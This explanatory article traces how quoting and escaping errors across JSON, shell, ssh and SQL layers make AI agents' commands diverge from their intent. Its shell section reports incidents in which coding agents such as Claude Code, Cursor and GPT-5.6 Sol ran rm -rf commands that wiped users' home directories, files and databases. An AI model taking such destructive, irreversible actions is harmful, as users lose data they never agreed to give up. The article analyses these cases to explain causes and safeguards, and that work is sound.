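# Quoting and Escaping Failures as a Model for Intent Loss in AI Agent Tool Chains

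## How one action passes through several parsers

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can run commands, edit files or query databases. The model produces only text, which other programs must parse before acting on it. Parsing splits a string of characters into structured parts, such as a command, its options and a file name. Usually several programs parse the text in turn, each by its own rules. If one of them reads a quotation mark, backslash or space differently from the program that wrote it, the computer can carry out an operation the agent never chose, even though no program has malfunctioned.

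Programmers encountered this problem in shell scripts and database queries long before agents existed, and they discuss it as quoting, escaping and injection. When it happens to an agent, the result is intent loss, a difference, introduced after the agent makes its choice, between the operation it meant and the one the computer carried out.

### From the tool call to the argument array

Suppose an agent decides to delete a folder, `old logs`, which has a space in its name. It issues a tool call, a request in a set format that the surrounding software perform an operation. In the flow that OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes, a developer defines each function by a schema in JSON (a text format for structured data), the model supplies the data, and the developer's own code acts on it. The software that reads the model's output, runs its tool calls and returns the results is the harness.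 If the tool runs shell commands, the call looks roughly like this:

```
{"tool": "shell", "command": "rm -r \"old logs\""}
```

Here `rm` is the Unix program that removes files, and `-r` makes it remove a folder with everything inside. The backslashes belong to JSON. A JSON string begins and ends with a quotation mark, so a quotation mark inside the string needs a sign that it is not the end. The format's internet standard, Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, obliges writers to escape quotation marks, backslashes and control characters. Escaping means altering single characters, often with a backslash, so that the next parser recovers the original text. The harness parses the JSON, and the backslashes disappear:

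```
rm -r "old logs"
```

This line goes to a shell, the program that interprets commands on Unix-like systems. The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for such systems, lays down how a shell must read it. The shell moves through the characters and builds up words; a blank outside quotes ends a word, and the shell discards it. So `rm` is one word and `-r` is another. The quotation mark then turns off the special meaning of the blank, and the space between `old` and `logs` becomes an ordinary character inside a longer word. That is quoting: marking a stretch of text so that a parser takes some or all of its characters literally. Next comes expansion, in which the shell replaces symbols such as a tilde, a variable or a wildcard with other text. This command contains nothing to expand. Last of all the shell removes the quotation marks and starts `rm` with an argument array, a list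 of separate strings:

```
[0] rm
[1] -r
[2] old logs
```

The quotation marks never reach the command, according to the Wooledge wiki, a reference on shell scripting. `rm` doesn't need them because the list already separates the strings. (Windows programs generally receive one long string and split it themselves.) Every program along the way that splits text into structured parts is a parsing layer. The example has two, the JSON parser and the shell, or three if one counts `rm`, which has to recognise `-r` as an option rather than a file name.

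Now leave out the inner quotes:

```
{"tool": "shell", "command": "rm -r old logs"}
```

This is still valid JSON and still a valid shell command. The array that reaches `rm` has one more entry:

```
[0] rm
[1] -r
[2] old
[3] logs
```

`rm` now has two things to delete, `old` and `logs`. If neither exists, `rm` reports an error and the agent can try again. If the project also has a folder named `logs`, `rm` deletes it and leaves `old logs` in place. Nothing in the array shows that the last two strings were once a single name, so `rm` cannot detect the mistake. A well-formed tool call does not prevent this. It "guarantees the envelope", as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it in *QuoteBench*, a benchmark of shell commands written by language models, but the outcome still depends on the text inside.

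The quotes can also go missing when the model has made no mistake. Many programs build commands by interpolation, which means inserting a value into a string that a parser will then read. A harness with the template `rm -r NAME`, which replaces `NAME` with the folder name the model supplies, works for `logs` and `archive` but fails on `old logs`. Variable expansion can cause the same failure. If a shell variable `dir` holds the text `old logs`, the command `rm -r $dir` again gives `rm` two names, because a POSIX shell splits fields after it inserts variables. Writing `"$dir"` prevents this, since the shell does not split what it inserts between double quotes. Adding quotes can also cause an error. A tilde stands for the user's home directory only outside quotes, so an agent that writes `"~/old logs"` names a folder inside a directory literally called `~`.

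### The arithmetic of nesting

Agents often run one shell inside another, for instance to reach a remote machine or a container. The command `bash -c` does this by starting a new shell and giving it one string to run. Each outer layer then has to escape the commands inside it.

```
no wrapper     rm -r "old logs"
one wrapper    bash -c "rm -r \"old logs\""
two wrappers   bash -c "bash -c \"rm -r \\\"old logs\\\"\""
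```

A JSON tool call around the last line makes a third wrapper:

```
{"command": "bash -c \"bash -c \\\"rm -r \\\\\\\"old logs\\\\\\\"\\\"\""}
```

The quotation mark in front of `old` has gone from no backslashes to one, then three, then seven. A backslash is itself a special character, so each new layer doubles the existing backslashes and adds one for the quotation mark. After k layers, the mark therefore has 2^k − 1 backslashes. Here k counts only the layers that the mark must pass through as an ordinary character, not the innermost shell, which uses it as a quotation mark.

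The formula holds where every layer escapes both quotes and backslashes with a backslash. A chat-channel note by kurahaupo and ormaaj (2021) gives it for n layers of shells with the same proviso. Under other conventions, the text grows differently. A POSIX shell takes every character between single quotes literally, so a single quote cannot appear there. The `quote` function in Python's *shlex* module, a standard tool for splitting and quoting shell text, gets round this by closing the quoted stretch, adding the single quote between double quotes, and opening a new stretch. One character becomes five, three of them single quotes that the next layer must expand in the same way. The original mark takes up 17 characters after two layers and 53 after three, so growth is still exponential. For a name like `old logs`, which contains no single quote, the first layer adds only two characters.

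Escaping has to match the number of parsers, and too much does as much harm as too little. If the string `rm -r \"old logs\"` reaches a shell without first passing through a wrapper that removes the backslashes, each backslash makes the following quotation mark an ordinary character. The shell then splits the name at the space, and `rm` looks for `"old` and `logs"`. To write a correct command, a model therefore needs information about how many parsers stand between it and `rm`.

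That number is not always obvious, even to people. *SSH quoting*, a programmer's reply to a question on a company mailing list, traces a case through `ssh`, the usual program for running commands on another machine. The questioner had used it to run `bash -lc "cd /tmp;pwd"`, which should change to the directory `/tmp` and then print the current directory. The local shell removed the quotation marks and passed `ssh` a list of arguments in which `cd /tmp;pwd` was one string. But the protocol carries the command as a single string, so the client joined the arguments with spaces, and a shell on the remote machine parsed the result again. The semicolon was no longer inside quotes, so it separated two commands. As a result, `pwd` ran in the remote shell instead of the `bash` it had started, and printed the original directory.

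An agent that runs `ssh server rm -r "old logs"` to delete the folder has quoted the name correctly for the local shell, but the remote shell receives `rm -r old logs` and reads it as two names. Putting another pair of quotes around the whole remote command fixes this. The reply's author agrees that `ssh`'s behaviour is confusing but thinks it is probably impossible to fix because so many other tools rely on it.

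### The round-trip condition

In general terms, `ssh` turns a list into text from which nobody can recover the list. Computer scientists call the step from structure to text unparsing, and there is a simple condition for doing it correctly. Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe (2015), in *Towards More Security in Data Exchange*, take it over from earlier work on unparsers:

parse(unparse(x)) = x, for every x

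In their setting, x is an abstract syntax tree, the structure a program uses to hold a document in memory. For a shell command, x can be the argument array, such as the list `rm`, `-r`, `old logs`. Joining these strings with spaces gives `rm -r old logs`, which parses into four strings rather than the three in x.

The earlier work assumed that the values in the tree had come from a parser. Hermerschmidt and colleagues drop that assumption and require the round trip to succeed even when a value contains the language's control characters, so the unparser must encode those characters and the parser must decode them. They are concerned with attacks, and they call the data in a tree malicious when no document in the language parses to that tree. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so harmless data can meet it too. In a command language without quoting, `old logs` would count as malicious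 because no line of text could produce it as one argument.

The condition requires only that a structure survive conversion to text and back; the text itself may change. Python's `join` function, which turns a list into a command line, is documented as the inverse of `split`, which turns a command line into a list. Splitting `rm -r "old logs"` and joining the result yields `rm -r 'old logs'`. The change of quotes is harmless because both versions parse to the same list.

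When one language is embedded in another, Hermerschmidt and colleagues say to encode the innermost first and decode the outermost first. For a shell command inside JSON, the writer encodes the argument array as shell text, then encodes that text as a JSON string. At the other end, the JSON parser returns exactly the shell text, and the shell returns exactly the array. If every layer recovers exactly what was encoded for it, so does the whole chain, at any depth, but a single layer without an encoder breaks it. Nobody has to count backslashes. In an `ssh` example, the Python documentation quotes a file name for the remote shell, quotes the resulting command again for the local shell, and recovers the original list by splitting twice. It also recommends passing a program its arguments as a list where possible, which avoids the quoting.

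Whether quoted text survives a round trip depends on the parser that reads it. Python's maintainers, for example, do not guarantee that `quote` works on Windows or in shells that depart from POSIX. A parser mismatch occurs when one program reads text back correctly but another gives it a different structure. Attackers can exploit these mismatches, a technique that Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) formalised as the "parse tree differential attack" in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*.

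### Injection as a change in the parse tree

The round-trip condition tests software over every value it might handle. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gives a definition for judging a single command. It relies on the parse tree, a diagram of how a grammar divides up a text, with the whole command at the top and the smallest pieces as leaves. The paper models an application as a function that joins constant text, written by the programmer, with inputs that may have been filtered. The resulting command is an injection if it has a valid parse tree and at least one input is out of place in that tree. An input is in place when a single node, of a kind the programmer's policy permits, has exactly that input beneath it. *Command injection attacks, continuations, and the Lambek calculus* (Thielecke, 2016) describes the intuition as the programmer's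 unspoken assumption that the data will fit into the tree as a leaf. An injection breaks this assumption by rearranging the tree around the data.

For the folder, let the constant text be `rm -r` and the input be `old logs`, with a policy that permits a single word:

```
intended            carried out

command             command
 ├─ rm               ├─ rm
 ├─ -r               ├─ -r
 └─ old logs         ├─ old
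                     └─ logs
```

On the right, no single word covers the whole input, so the command meets the definition of an injection even though there was no attacker. The formal conditions involve only the string, the grammar and the policy, so a space in a folder name can fail the test for the same reason as a carefully crafted input. Su and Wassermann do write about malicious users throughout, and they explain their distinction by saying that such users try to break the programmer's constraints while normal users do not.

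The definition leaves out accidents that produce no valid tree. For example, an apostrophe in a surname such as O'Brian, which Su and Wassermann mention as a legitimate input, can end a quoted string too early. The rest usually does not parse, so the program reports an error. The `old logs` accident is more dangerous because the damaged command still makes sense. The change went further in the `ssh` case, where the text after the semicolon moved into program position, the slot whose content a parser interprets as instructions rather than data.

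Su and Wassermann's tool SQLCHECK runs this test in practice. It puts markers around each input, then parses the finished database query with a grammar that allows markers only around permitted pieces. It blocks any query that fails to parse. They tried it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. For each language, it stopped all 18,424 attack requests and let through all 3,824 legitimate ones, taking about three milliseconds per query. They had already proved that the method would give this result, and nobody had written the attacks with this check in mind, so the trial mainly confirms that the program works as proved. They extend the idea to shell commands but report no shell experiment. Databases also offer parameter binding, which sends a query's fixed text and its values separately, so the values can't alter the parse tree.

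The definition has two limits when applied to agents. First, the parse-tree test misses failures that happen during expansion, which the round-trip condition catches. For example, the shell parses `rm -r $dir` with `$dir` as one word and splits its value into two names only afterwards. Second, the parse-tree test needs a boundary between constant text and input. In a web application, the programmer writes the constant text and the user types the input. An agent often writes the entire command, so the boundary has to come from knowledge of what the agent was trying to do.

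### Intent loss and bad judgement

Su and Wassermann treat the constant parts of a query as the programmer's intention, so they don't count it as an injection when a programmer mistakenly writes a query that drops a needed table. The same distinction separates intent loss from bad judgement. Suppose the agent decides that the folder `old logs` is disposable when it holds the only copy of an audit trail. The agent quotes the name correctly, `rm` receives one name, and one folder disappears. The user loses the data because the agent decided badly, and better escaping would only make the command carry out that decision more reliably.

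An agent's intent is the operation it chooses, and writing the command is the first step in encoding that intent. An agent that is trying to delete `old logs` but omits the quotation marks has made an encoding error. Intent loss therefore includes errors in the command the model writes, as well as damage that a harness or remote shell does to a correct command. Distinguishing the two requires a record of the text at every layer.

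Identifying a quoting failure also requires some evidence of what the agent meant, which the command alone does not provide. `rm -r old logs` is correct if the agent wants to delete two folders, `old` and `logs`. The strongest evidence comes from a task that specifies the result in advance. Each task in Li and colleagues' work prescribes an exact final state, such as the contents of a file, and a checker compares the outcome with it. Real requests are looser, and "Free up some disk space" does not determine which folders to delete.

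If the harness asks the model to explain each command in a separate field, that description can help show what the model intended. "Delete the folder old logs" never passes through the shell, so a shell quoting error can't change it. Logged reasoning can also help if it names the path. Neither is conclusive, because both come from the model that wrote the command. A description like "clean up logs" could refer to one folder named "old logs" or two named "old" and "logs", and a reasoning log may omit or misstate why the model chose the command.

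Without these, the circumstances may still indicate what was intended. If the disk held a folder called `old logs` but nothing called `old`, a plan to delete two folders is unlikely. If `old logs`, `old` and `logs` all existed, and only the command and the damage remain as evidence, lost quotation marks and a deliberate deletion of two folders fit equally well, and analyzing the command text can't show which occurred.

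## The Unix shell: from installer scripts to coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work by writing commands for a Unix shell, which rewrites every command in a fixed series of steps before running it. The command that runs "may differ quite a bit" from the text someone typed, according to the teaching notes *order of processing*. Several well-known deletion accidents, in installers and later in coding agents, happened because one of these steps produced something that whoever wrote the command had not expected.

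### What the shell does to a line

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, first cuts a line into tokens and then carries out the expansions in the order that GNU's *Shell Expansions*, a chapter of the Bash manual, sets out. (Brace expansion, a shorthand for writing several similar words at once, comes before the rest and plays no part in these accidents.)

Suppose the home directory is `/home/ana`, the variable `dir` holds `old logs`, and the current folder contains two files named `may 1.log` and `may 2.log`. The command `ls ~/cache $dir "$dir" *.log`, which only lists files, goes through these stages. Bars mark the boundaries between words.

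```
tokens             ls | ~/cache | $dir | "$dir" | *.log
tilde, variables   ls | /home/ana/cache | old logs | "old logs" | *.log
word splitting     ls | /home/ana/cache | old | logs | "old logs" | *.log
wildcards          ls | /home/ana/cache | old | logs | "old logs" | may 1.log | may 2.log
quote removal      ls | /home/ana/cache | old | logs | old logs | may 1.log | may 2.log
```

The shell splits the unquoted copy of `old logs` but not the quoted one, then replaces the wildcard pattern with the names of matching files. According to an older edition of the manual, *Shell Expansions*, only brace expansion, word splitting and wildcards can change the number of words, apart from a couple of special forms. These steps can turn one name into two, or into the names of everything in a directory.

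Some consequences of the order are easy to get wrong. Both log files have spaces in their names, but the shell doesn't split them because it expands wildcards after splitting words. *Filename Trouble* (2005), an article on awkward file names, points out that a name entered through a wildcard is therefore safe, while the same name in an unquoted variable is not. A tilde inside a variable's value stays a tilde, but an asterisk there turns into a list of files unless the variable is in quotes. Quotation marks inside a value have no effect on splitting, and Bash removes only the ones in the original line. A programmer who stores `"old logs"` in a variable, marks included, and uses the variable unquoted gets two words with a stray quotation mark on each.

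The shell passes what remains to the operating system by calling `execve`, which starts a program. The call takes the program's path, the argument array and the environment, which is a list of settings such as `HOME=/home/ana`. The new program gets its own copy of the environment. `ls` therefore receives seven strings in the argument array, counting its own name.

Each argument string can hold any byte except zero, which marks its end. David Wheeler's blog post *Fixing Unix/Linux/POSIX Filenames* (2009) explains that a file name can be almost any sequence of bytes, but cannot contain the zero byte or a slash, which always separates directories. Any path therefore fits into an argument string without escaping. The difficulty arises when the path must first pass through a line of shell text.

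### A stray space and an empty variable

In May 2011 the installer for Bumblebee, a program that let Linux laptops with two graphics chips use the Nvidia one, contained a line that *bash coding style*, a collection of shell advice and mishaps, reproduces from the project's code:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

Martin Juhl, the maintainer, had meant a single path beginning `/usr/lib`. The space after `/usr` split it into two paths. `/usr` holds most of the installed software on a Linux system. The `-f` option stops `rm` from asking for confirmation or complaining about files that don't exist.

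Lévesque (2011), in the mailing-list thread *nvidia/nvidia systems*, described trying the installer on a test partition. It stopped halfway and "I was left with no /usr directory", Lévesque wrote. Juhl apologised the same day and said the bug was fixed, and Lévesque then reinstalled the program without trouble. The mistake became famous in June. In *The /usr bug*, Juhl (2011) counted 200,000 visits in 24 hours and estimated that no more than a handful of people had lost anything.

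*bash coding style* concludes that quoting matters but says quotes would have helped only slightly. For this slip, they would have helped a good deal. With quotes around the whole path, `rm` would have looked for a single path containing a space, found nothing and, because of `-f`, finished silently. But the usual advice is to quote variables, which would not have prompted anyone to add quotes here, because the line has no variable and the intended path has no special characters.

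Quoting cannot always protect against a stray space. *Bad coding day* (2011) quotes Curtis Hovey, a developer who had made a mistake like Bumblebee's years earlier. In 2002 he changed to `/usr/lib` and typed `sudo rm -rf medusa/ *`, presumably meaning to delete the contents of `medusa`. The asterisk has to stay outside quotes to work as a wildcard. Once a space separates it from `medusa/`, it matches everything in the current directory, however carefully the rest of the line is quoted.

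An accident with Apple's iTunes 2.0 installer in 2001 fits the textbook rule better. *bash coding style* reprints an anonymous Slashdot comment which says that the installer deleted old copies of iTunes with a command that didn't quote the variable containing the drive's name. On a machine with drives named `Disk` and `Disk 1`, installing on `Disk 1` made the shell split the path at the space, so the first argument to `rm` ended at `Disk` and the command deleted the wrong drive. The commenter reported that Apple's corrected installer had quotation marks around the path. If this account is right, the original command worked for every drive whose name had no space.

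Steam, Valve's game shop and launcher, shows how a deletion can go wrong even with the quotes in place. On 14 January 2015 a user named keyvin filed a bug report, which Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces. Keyvin had moved Steam's folder to another drive and put a link in the old location. Steam failed to start, crashed, and reinstalled itself on the next attempt. According to the report, it had also deleted every file the user owned, from the root directory down, including those on a 3-terabyte external drive that held the backups.

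Two lines of Steam's start-up script matter here:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The opening line works out which folder Steam is in. `$0` is the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which normally leaves the folder. The script changes to that folder and, if the change succeeds, prints the full path, which the shell stores in `STEAMROOT`. But if someone starts the script as `bash steam.sh`, `$0` contains no slash, so nothing is removed and `cd` fails because it is given a file instead of a folder. Nothing is printed, so `STEAMROOT` is empty. The quoted part of the deletion command then becomes a single slash, and the asterisk after it matches every entry in the root directory.

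bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* adds that the deletion was part of a reset option, and that users had found it also ran when Steam's data directory was missing. File permissions protected the operating system from an ordinary user's `rm`, but not that user's own files on any mounted drive. Keyvin was unsure what had set off the bug, and PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* passed on the advice not to move the folder.

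The quoting in Steam's script worked. The shell inserted the value of `STEAMROOT` into the command without splitting it, but the value was empty. This is a failure of reference, because the programmers used the variable to refer to Steam's folder and it referred to nothing when the deletion ran. It is still intent loss, since nobody at Valve meant to delete the root directory. The failed `cd` returned an error status, but the script continued without checking it.

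*bash coding style* lists two further deletions that help separate lost intent from errors of judgement. In 2015 Red Hat's testers caught a restart script for Squid, a web proxy, that ran `rm -rf $SQUID_PIDFILE_DIR/*`. The variable was apparently empty, though the collection offers only guesses as to why, and the result was the same as with Steam. In 2012 a version manager for Node.js named `n` deleted folders such as `/usr/local/lib` before putting its own files there. Its variable held the expected value and the shell produced the expected path, so the computer did what the developer meant. The error was in the developer's judgement that nothing else was stored in those folders.

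### What each remedy covers

The basic rule is to put double quotes around every variable and command substitution, the `$(...)` form that inserts a command's output. *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell* (2023), a copy of Wheeler's rules, allows exceptions only where the value is certain to be alphanumeric or the programmer has prepared for it to be unquoted. It also recommends setting `IFS`, the variable that lists the characters at which the shell splits, to only newline and tab. The shell then doesn't split an unquoted `$dir` that holds `old logs`. This is an incomplete backup to quoting, because file names can also contain newlines and tabs, and an asterisk in an unquoted value still acts as a wildcard.

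For empty variables the obvious safeguard is `set -u`, which makes a script stop when it uses a variable that has no value. It would not have saved Steam's users. As *bash coding style* explains, the script had set `STEAMROOT`, only to an empty string, and `set -u` accepts that. ShellCheck's *SC2115*, a warning from a program that inspects shell scripts for mistakes, uses Steam's line as its example and recommends this instead:

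```
rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*
```

The `:?` makes the command fail if the variable is unset or empty. If the value comes from another command, ShellCheck advises storing it in a variable and then testing it, because even a simple command can fail to start when the system is short of resources, leaving the value empty. But *bash coding style* mentions that `STEAMROOT` could also be `/` if the script sat in the root directory, which `:?` would not catch because `/` isn't empty.

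Quoting also fails when a variable is supposed to hold several arguments, or possibly none. *Filename Trouble* warns against storing a series of paths in one variable, because the shell splits the paths at their spaces if the variable is unquoted and passes them all as one long name if it is quoted. Code Climate's copy of ShellCheck's advice describes a variable `debug` that holds either `-x` or nothing. When the variable is empty, `"$debug"` still passes an empty argument, which the program may take for a file name.

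A Bash array solves both problems. The form `"${args[@]}"` turns each element into exactly one argument, whatever characters it contains, and turns an empty array into no arguments. The result is the argument array that `execve` expects. A program in another language can pass its list directly to `execve` without a shell. Tildes, dollar signs and asterisks are then ordinary characters, so the program has to look up the home directory and match file names itself.

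Argument arrays don't determine how the receiving program reads its arguments. Wheeler's article emphasizes file names that begin with a hyphen. If someone runs `rm *` in a folder containing a file named `-r`, the shell passes the name unchanged, but `rm`'s own parser mistakes it for the option to delete folders. By convention, the argument `--` marks the end of the options, so `rm -- *` treats everything that follows as a name. Writing `rm ./*` also works because every name then begins with `./`, and this prefix works even with programs that don't recognise `--`.

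Such names need not come from an attacker, but anyone who can create a file on a shared system or supply one in an archive can choose its name. Wheeler therefore treats loose rules for file names as a security problem, and notes that they cause trouble in every programming language and are especially tricky in shells. *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell* (Wheeler 2010, revised 2025) observes that many scripts handle file names incorrectly, some programming books teach incorrect methods, and even the POSIX standard sometimes gets it wrong. Language models learn to write shell commands partly from scripts and books like these, and may well have learned some of the same mistakes.

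### Tildes in agents' commands

On 28 November 2025, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filed issue 12637 in its public bug tracker. According to a summary by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, Claude Code had earlier created a folder literally named `~` by mistake. When it later tried to remove the folder, it ran `rm -rf ~` without quoting the tilde. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory, and `rm` began deleting files there.

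This is a simple quoting failure, and probably the second of two. Docker does not explain how the folder named `~` was created. The agent may have quoted the tilde, as in the earlier `"~/old logs"`, or used a tool that creates files without a shell and so never expands the tilde. A directory listing correctly shows the folder's name as `~`, but when that name is copied into a shell command without quotes, the shell expands it to the user's home directory.

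Either quotes or a prefix would have prevented the deletion, since both `'~'` and `./~` refer to the folder itself. Passing the arguments as an array without a shell would also have worked, because `rm` does not expand tildes and would have looked for an entry named `~`. The double hyphen, which marks what follows as a file name, would not have helped. The shell expands the tilde before `rm` starts, so `rm` would still have received the home directory's path.

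Ten days later, on 8 December, a Reddit user with the name LovesWorkin posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Claude later went through the log and picked out this command, which Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the next day:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
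```

The shell expanded the last argument to the home directory. According to Docker, the user lost documents, application data and the keychain where macOS stores passwords, and could not recover the files. The tilde would have caused the loss even without the trailing slash that Docker blames.

Nobody outside Anthropic has shown why the tilde was there. Claude said the agent "accidentally included" it, but only after reading a log, and that describes the command without explaining its cause. Docker guesses that the model took "clean up" to include the home directory, wrote the tilde as a harmless separator, or copied a pattern from its training data. The first guess would make this a case of bad judgement, because the agent would have meant to delete the home directory. Under the other two, the tilde didn't correspond to any target the model had chosen.

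Issue 12637 suggests another possibility, that the repository contained a folder named `~`. A listing that marks folders with a slash would then have shown `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` and `~/` together, and the agent could simply have copied them. In that case, the deletion would be a quoting failure like the earlier one. The command fits both this explanation and the others, so telling them apart would require a listing of the repository from before the deletion.

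A user of the code editor Cursor reported something similar in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*. The user had asked for help with a problem in a JavaScript project on a Mac, and the assistant ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`. macOS protections blocked part of the deletion, but the user still lost personal files outside the project. The second half of the command lists the current folder, so the agent may have meant to remove a stray item from the project. This is a guess from one line of text, and the report alone can't confirm it.

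Docker presents these cases and two others as one story, though the evidence for the other two is different. In October 2025 Mike Wolak reported in issue 10077 that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root directory on an Ubuntu system. The log showed thousands of permission errors for system folders, and all of Wolak's files were gone. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise a desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder of family photographs, which Davidov recovered from a cloud backup. Docker argues that all of these agents ran with the user's full permissions and no barrier between their commands and the disk. That is a good reason to contain agents whatever caused the deletions, but it doesn't show that the deletions had the same cause. Neither the Wolak summary nor the Davidov summary includes enough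 of the command to show a quoting failure.

Wolak's report raises a problem for human approval, because he had not switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. Docker attributes the loss to the permission system's failure to detect how the command would expand before the user approved it. When a prompt displays the command as written, the user has to predict what the shell will do to it. An attentive user could catch a `~/` at the end of a list of folders, but checking `$dir/` would require looking up the variable's current value, and a tired user would probably just approve the command.

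User reports like these show that such deletions happen, but not how often, because people who lose nothing have no reason to post. Li and colleagues' QuoteBench measures error rates under controlled conditions.

### The home directory as a temporary folder

In July 2026 developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, was deleting their files. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions one developer who lost nearly everything on a Mac, and cites reports of deleted production databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI incident register entry whose summary is AI-written, also records deleted files and databases.

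Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, responded with an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions occurred most often when Codex had full access to the machine, with neither a sandbox nor auto review, a check that examines risky actions and can reject them. According to Sottiaux, the model in these cases tries to override `HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path, to point to a temporary directory, and then "mistakenly deletes $HOME instead".

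Programs often store settings and caches under `HOME`, so pointing it at an empty temporary folder is a reasonable way to run a test without touching the user's own files. The folder then has to be deleted. If the override has ended by then, or never took effect where the deletion runs, a command that deletes `$HOME` would target the user's real home directory.

Sottiaux did not quote a command in this statement, so the exact slip is uncertain, but the shell's rules provide at least two ways for an override to miss its target. One concerns the order of processing. This harmless line prints the original home directory:

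```
HOME=/tmp/scratch echo "$HOME"
```

In a command such as `HOME=/tmp/job ls "$HOME"`, the shell expands `$HOME` before it applies the setting at the front, so `ls` receives the old path. The new value reaches only the environment of the program the shell is about to start. Each program gets a copy of its parent's environment and cannot change the original, so if a harness starts a new shell for every tool call, an override made in one call is gone by the next. An agent that still relies on the override will clean up the wrong directory.

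Quotation marks make no difference in either situation. `"$HOME"` is correctly quoted and expands to the path of the real home directory as a single argument. As with Steam, the problem is what the variable refers to. `STEAMROOT` had lost its value, but `HOME` still had its old one and would have passed a test for empty variables such as `:?`. Techzine blurs this difference by paraphrasing the incident as the model "accidentally clears the $HOME environment variable". Clearing a variable deletes no files by itself, and Sottiaux's own wording, like the reports of lost home directories, points to deletion of the directory.

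It is safer to give the temporary folder its own variable than to reuse one that already refers to something valuable. If that variable is unset in a later shell, it expands to an empty string, which `:?` catches. Writing out a full path such as `/tmp/scratch` is safer still, because the agent then doesn't depend on any variable. Passing the command as an argument array without a shell would enforce full paths, since `$HOME` would reach `rm` as five ordinary characters and `rm` would find no such file.

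Sottiaux's account is credible because it describes a specific mechanism and OpenAI could examine the affected sessions. But it comes from the vendor, it covers only a few reports, and "most commonly" allows for other causes. It does not obviously explain the deleted databases, which would have disappeared with a home directory only if their files were stored there. OpenAI had also reported in its GPT-5.6 model card that, in simulated deployments, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take serious actions that a user would object to, a category that includes deleting data. Some of the July deletions may therefore have been bad decisions by the agent rather than the result of a misdirected variable.

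OpenAI's immediate response was to change the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux calling such incidents extremely rare and promising a detailed post-mortem. In August, 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* again traced the deletions to temporary clean-up commands that reused variables such as `$HOME`. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a news briefing of 20 August that relies on The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it.

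Such a check is more reliable after the shell has expanded the command. A check on the command's text has only the characters `$HOME` and must work out their value in the environment where `rm` will run. If it looks up the variable in a different process, it can approve deleting a temporary folder while the shell deletes the real home directory. A check on the finished argument array avoids this problem because the shell has already replaced every tilde, variable and wildcard with the paths that `rm` will use. It could also have stopped the home directory deletions in November and December, without establishing why the tilde was there.

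Even there, the check needs a rule about which paths are off limits. A home directory is easy to include, but if an agent intends the path `old logs` and the shell splits it into `old` and `logs`, a check for dangerous targets would not flag either one, because both are ordinary project folders. Sandboxes have a similar limit. In Docker's product, the tilde refers to the project's workspace, so the December command would have left the rest of the Mac untouched but still deleted the project.

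## SQL: from escaped strings to bound parameters

Most databases accept commands in SQL, a language for searching and changing tables of data. As with the shell, a program can build an SQL command by interpolation, and the inserted value can then change what the command means. But databases have long let programs send values separately from the command, so the values don't need quoting.

### A surname with an apostrophe

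Suppose a program looks up customers by surname. It inserts the name between two single quotes, which mark a string in SQL:

```
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

This works until the customer is called d'Arcy, an example from libpqxx's *String escaping*, a documentation page for a C++ database library:

```
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'd'Arcy'
```

The string now ends after the `d`. `Arcy` is outside the quotes, where the parser reads text as keywords and column names, and the last quotation mark opens a string that never closes, so the database rejects the query with an error. The page's author was born in 's-Gravenhage, the Dutch name for The Hague, whose leading apostrophe would end the string before the name's first letter.

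The error itself is harmless, but part of the value has become query text. If the altered query is valid SQL, the database runs it even though the programmer didn't intend it. Causing this deliberately is called SQL injection.

### The 1998 article

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) reported that Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one batch, even on a single line with no separator. If a web page inserted a visitor's text into a query, the visitor could add a second command. That command ran under the page's own database login, so the visitor needed no password.

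The pseudonym belonged to Jeff Forristal. *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013) describes him as one of the first people to document the flaw, and his Black Hat speaker biography, *Jeff Forristal*, credits him with the flaw's "first publicized recognition". According to the *Phrack* article, a colleague had told Microsoft about the behaviour, and the company answered that it was not a problem. That answer was defensible as an account of what the server did, since it had executed exactly the text it received.

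Forristal compared two Microsoft technologies for building web pages, IDC and ASP. IDC doubled each single quote in a visitor's input, which is how SQL writes a single quote inside a string. It would have sent the name d'Arcy as `'d''Arcy'`, and the database would have recovered the original. ASP left the doubling to the programmer.

Yet IDC pages were vulnerable too. A query for a phone number compares a column with an unquoted number, as in `WHERE phone=5551212`. Anything added after the digits becomes part of the query, even if it contains no quotation marks. IDC's doubling of quotation marks was correct for values inside strings, but it didn't protect this query.

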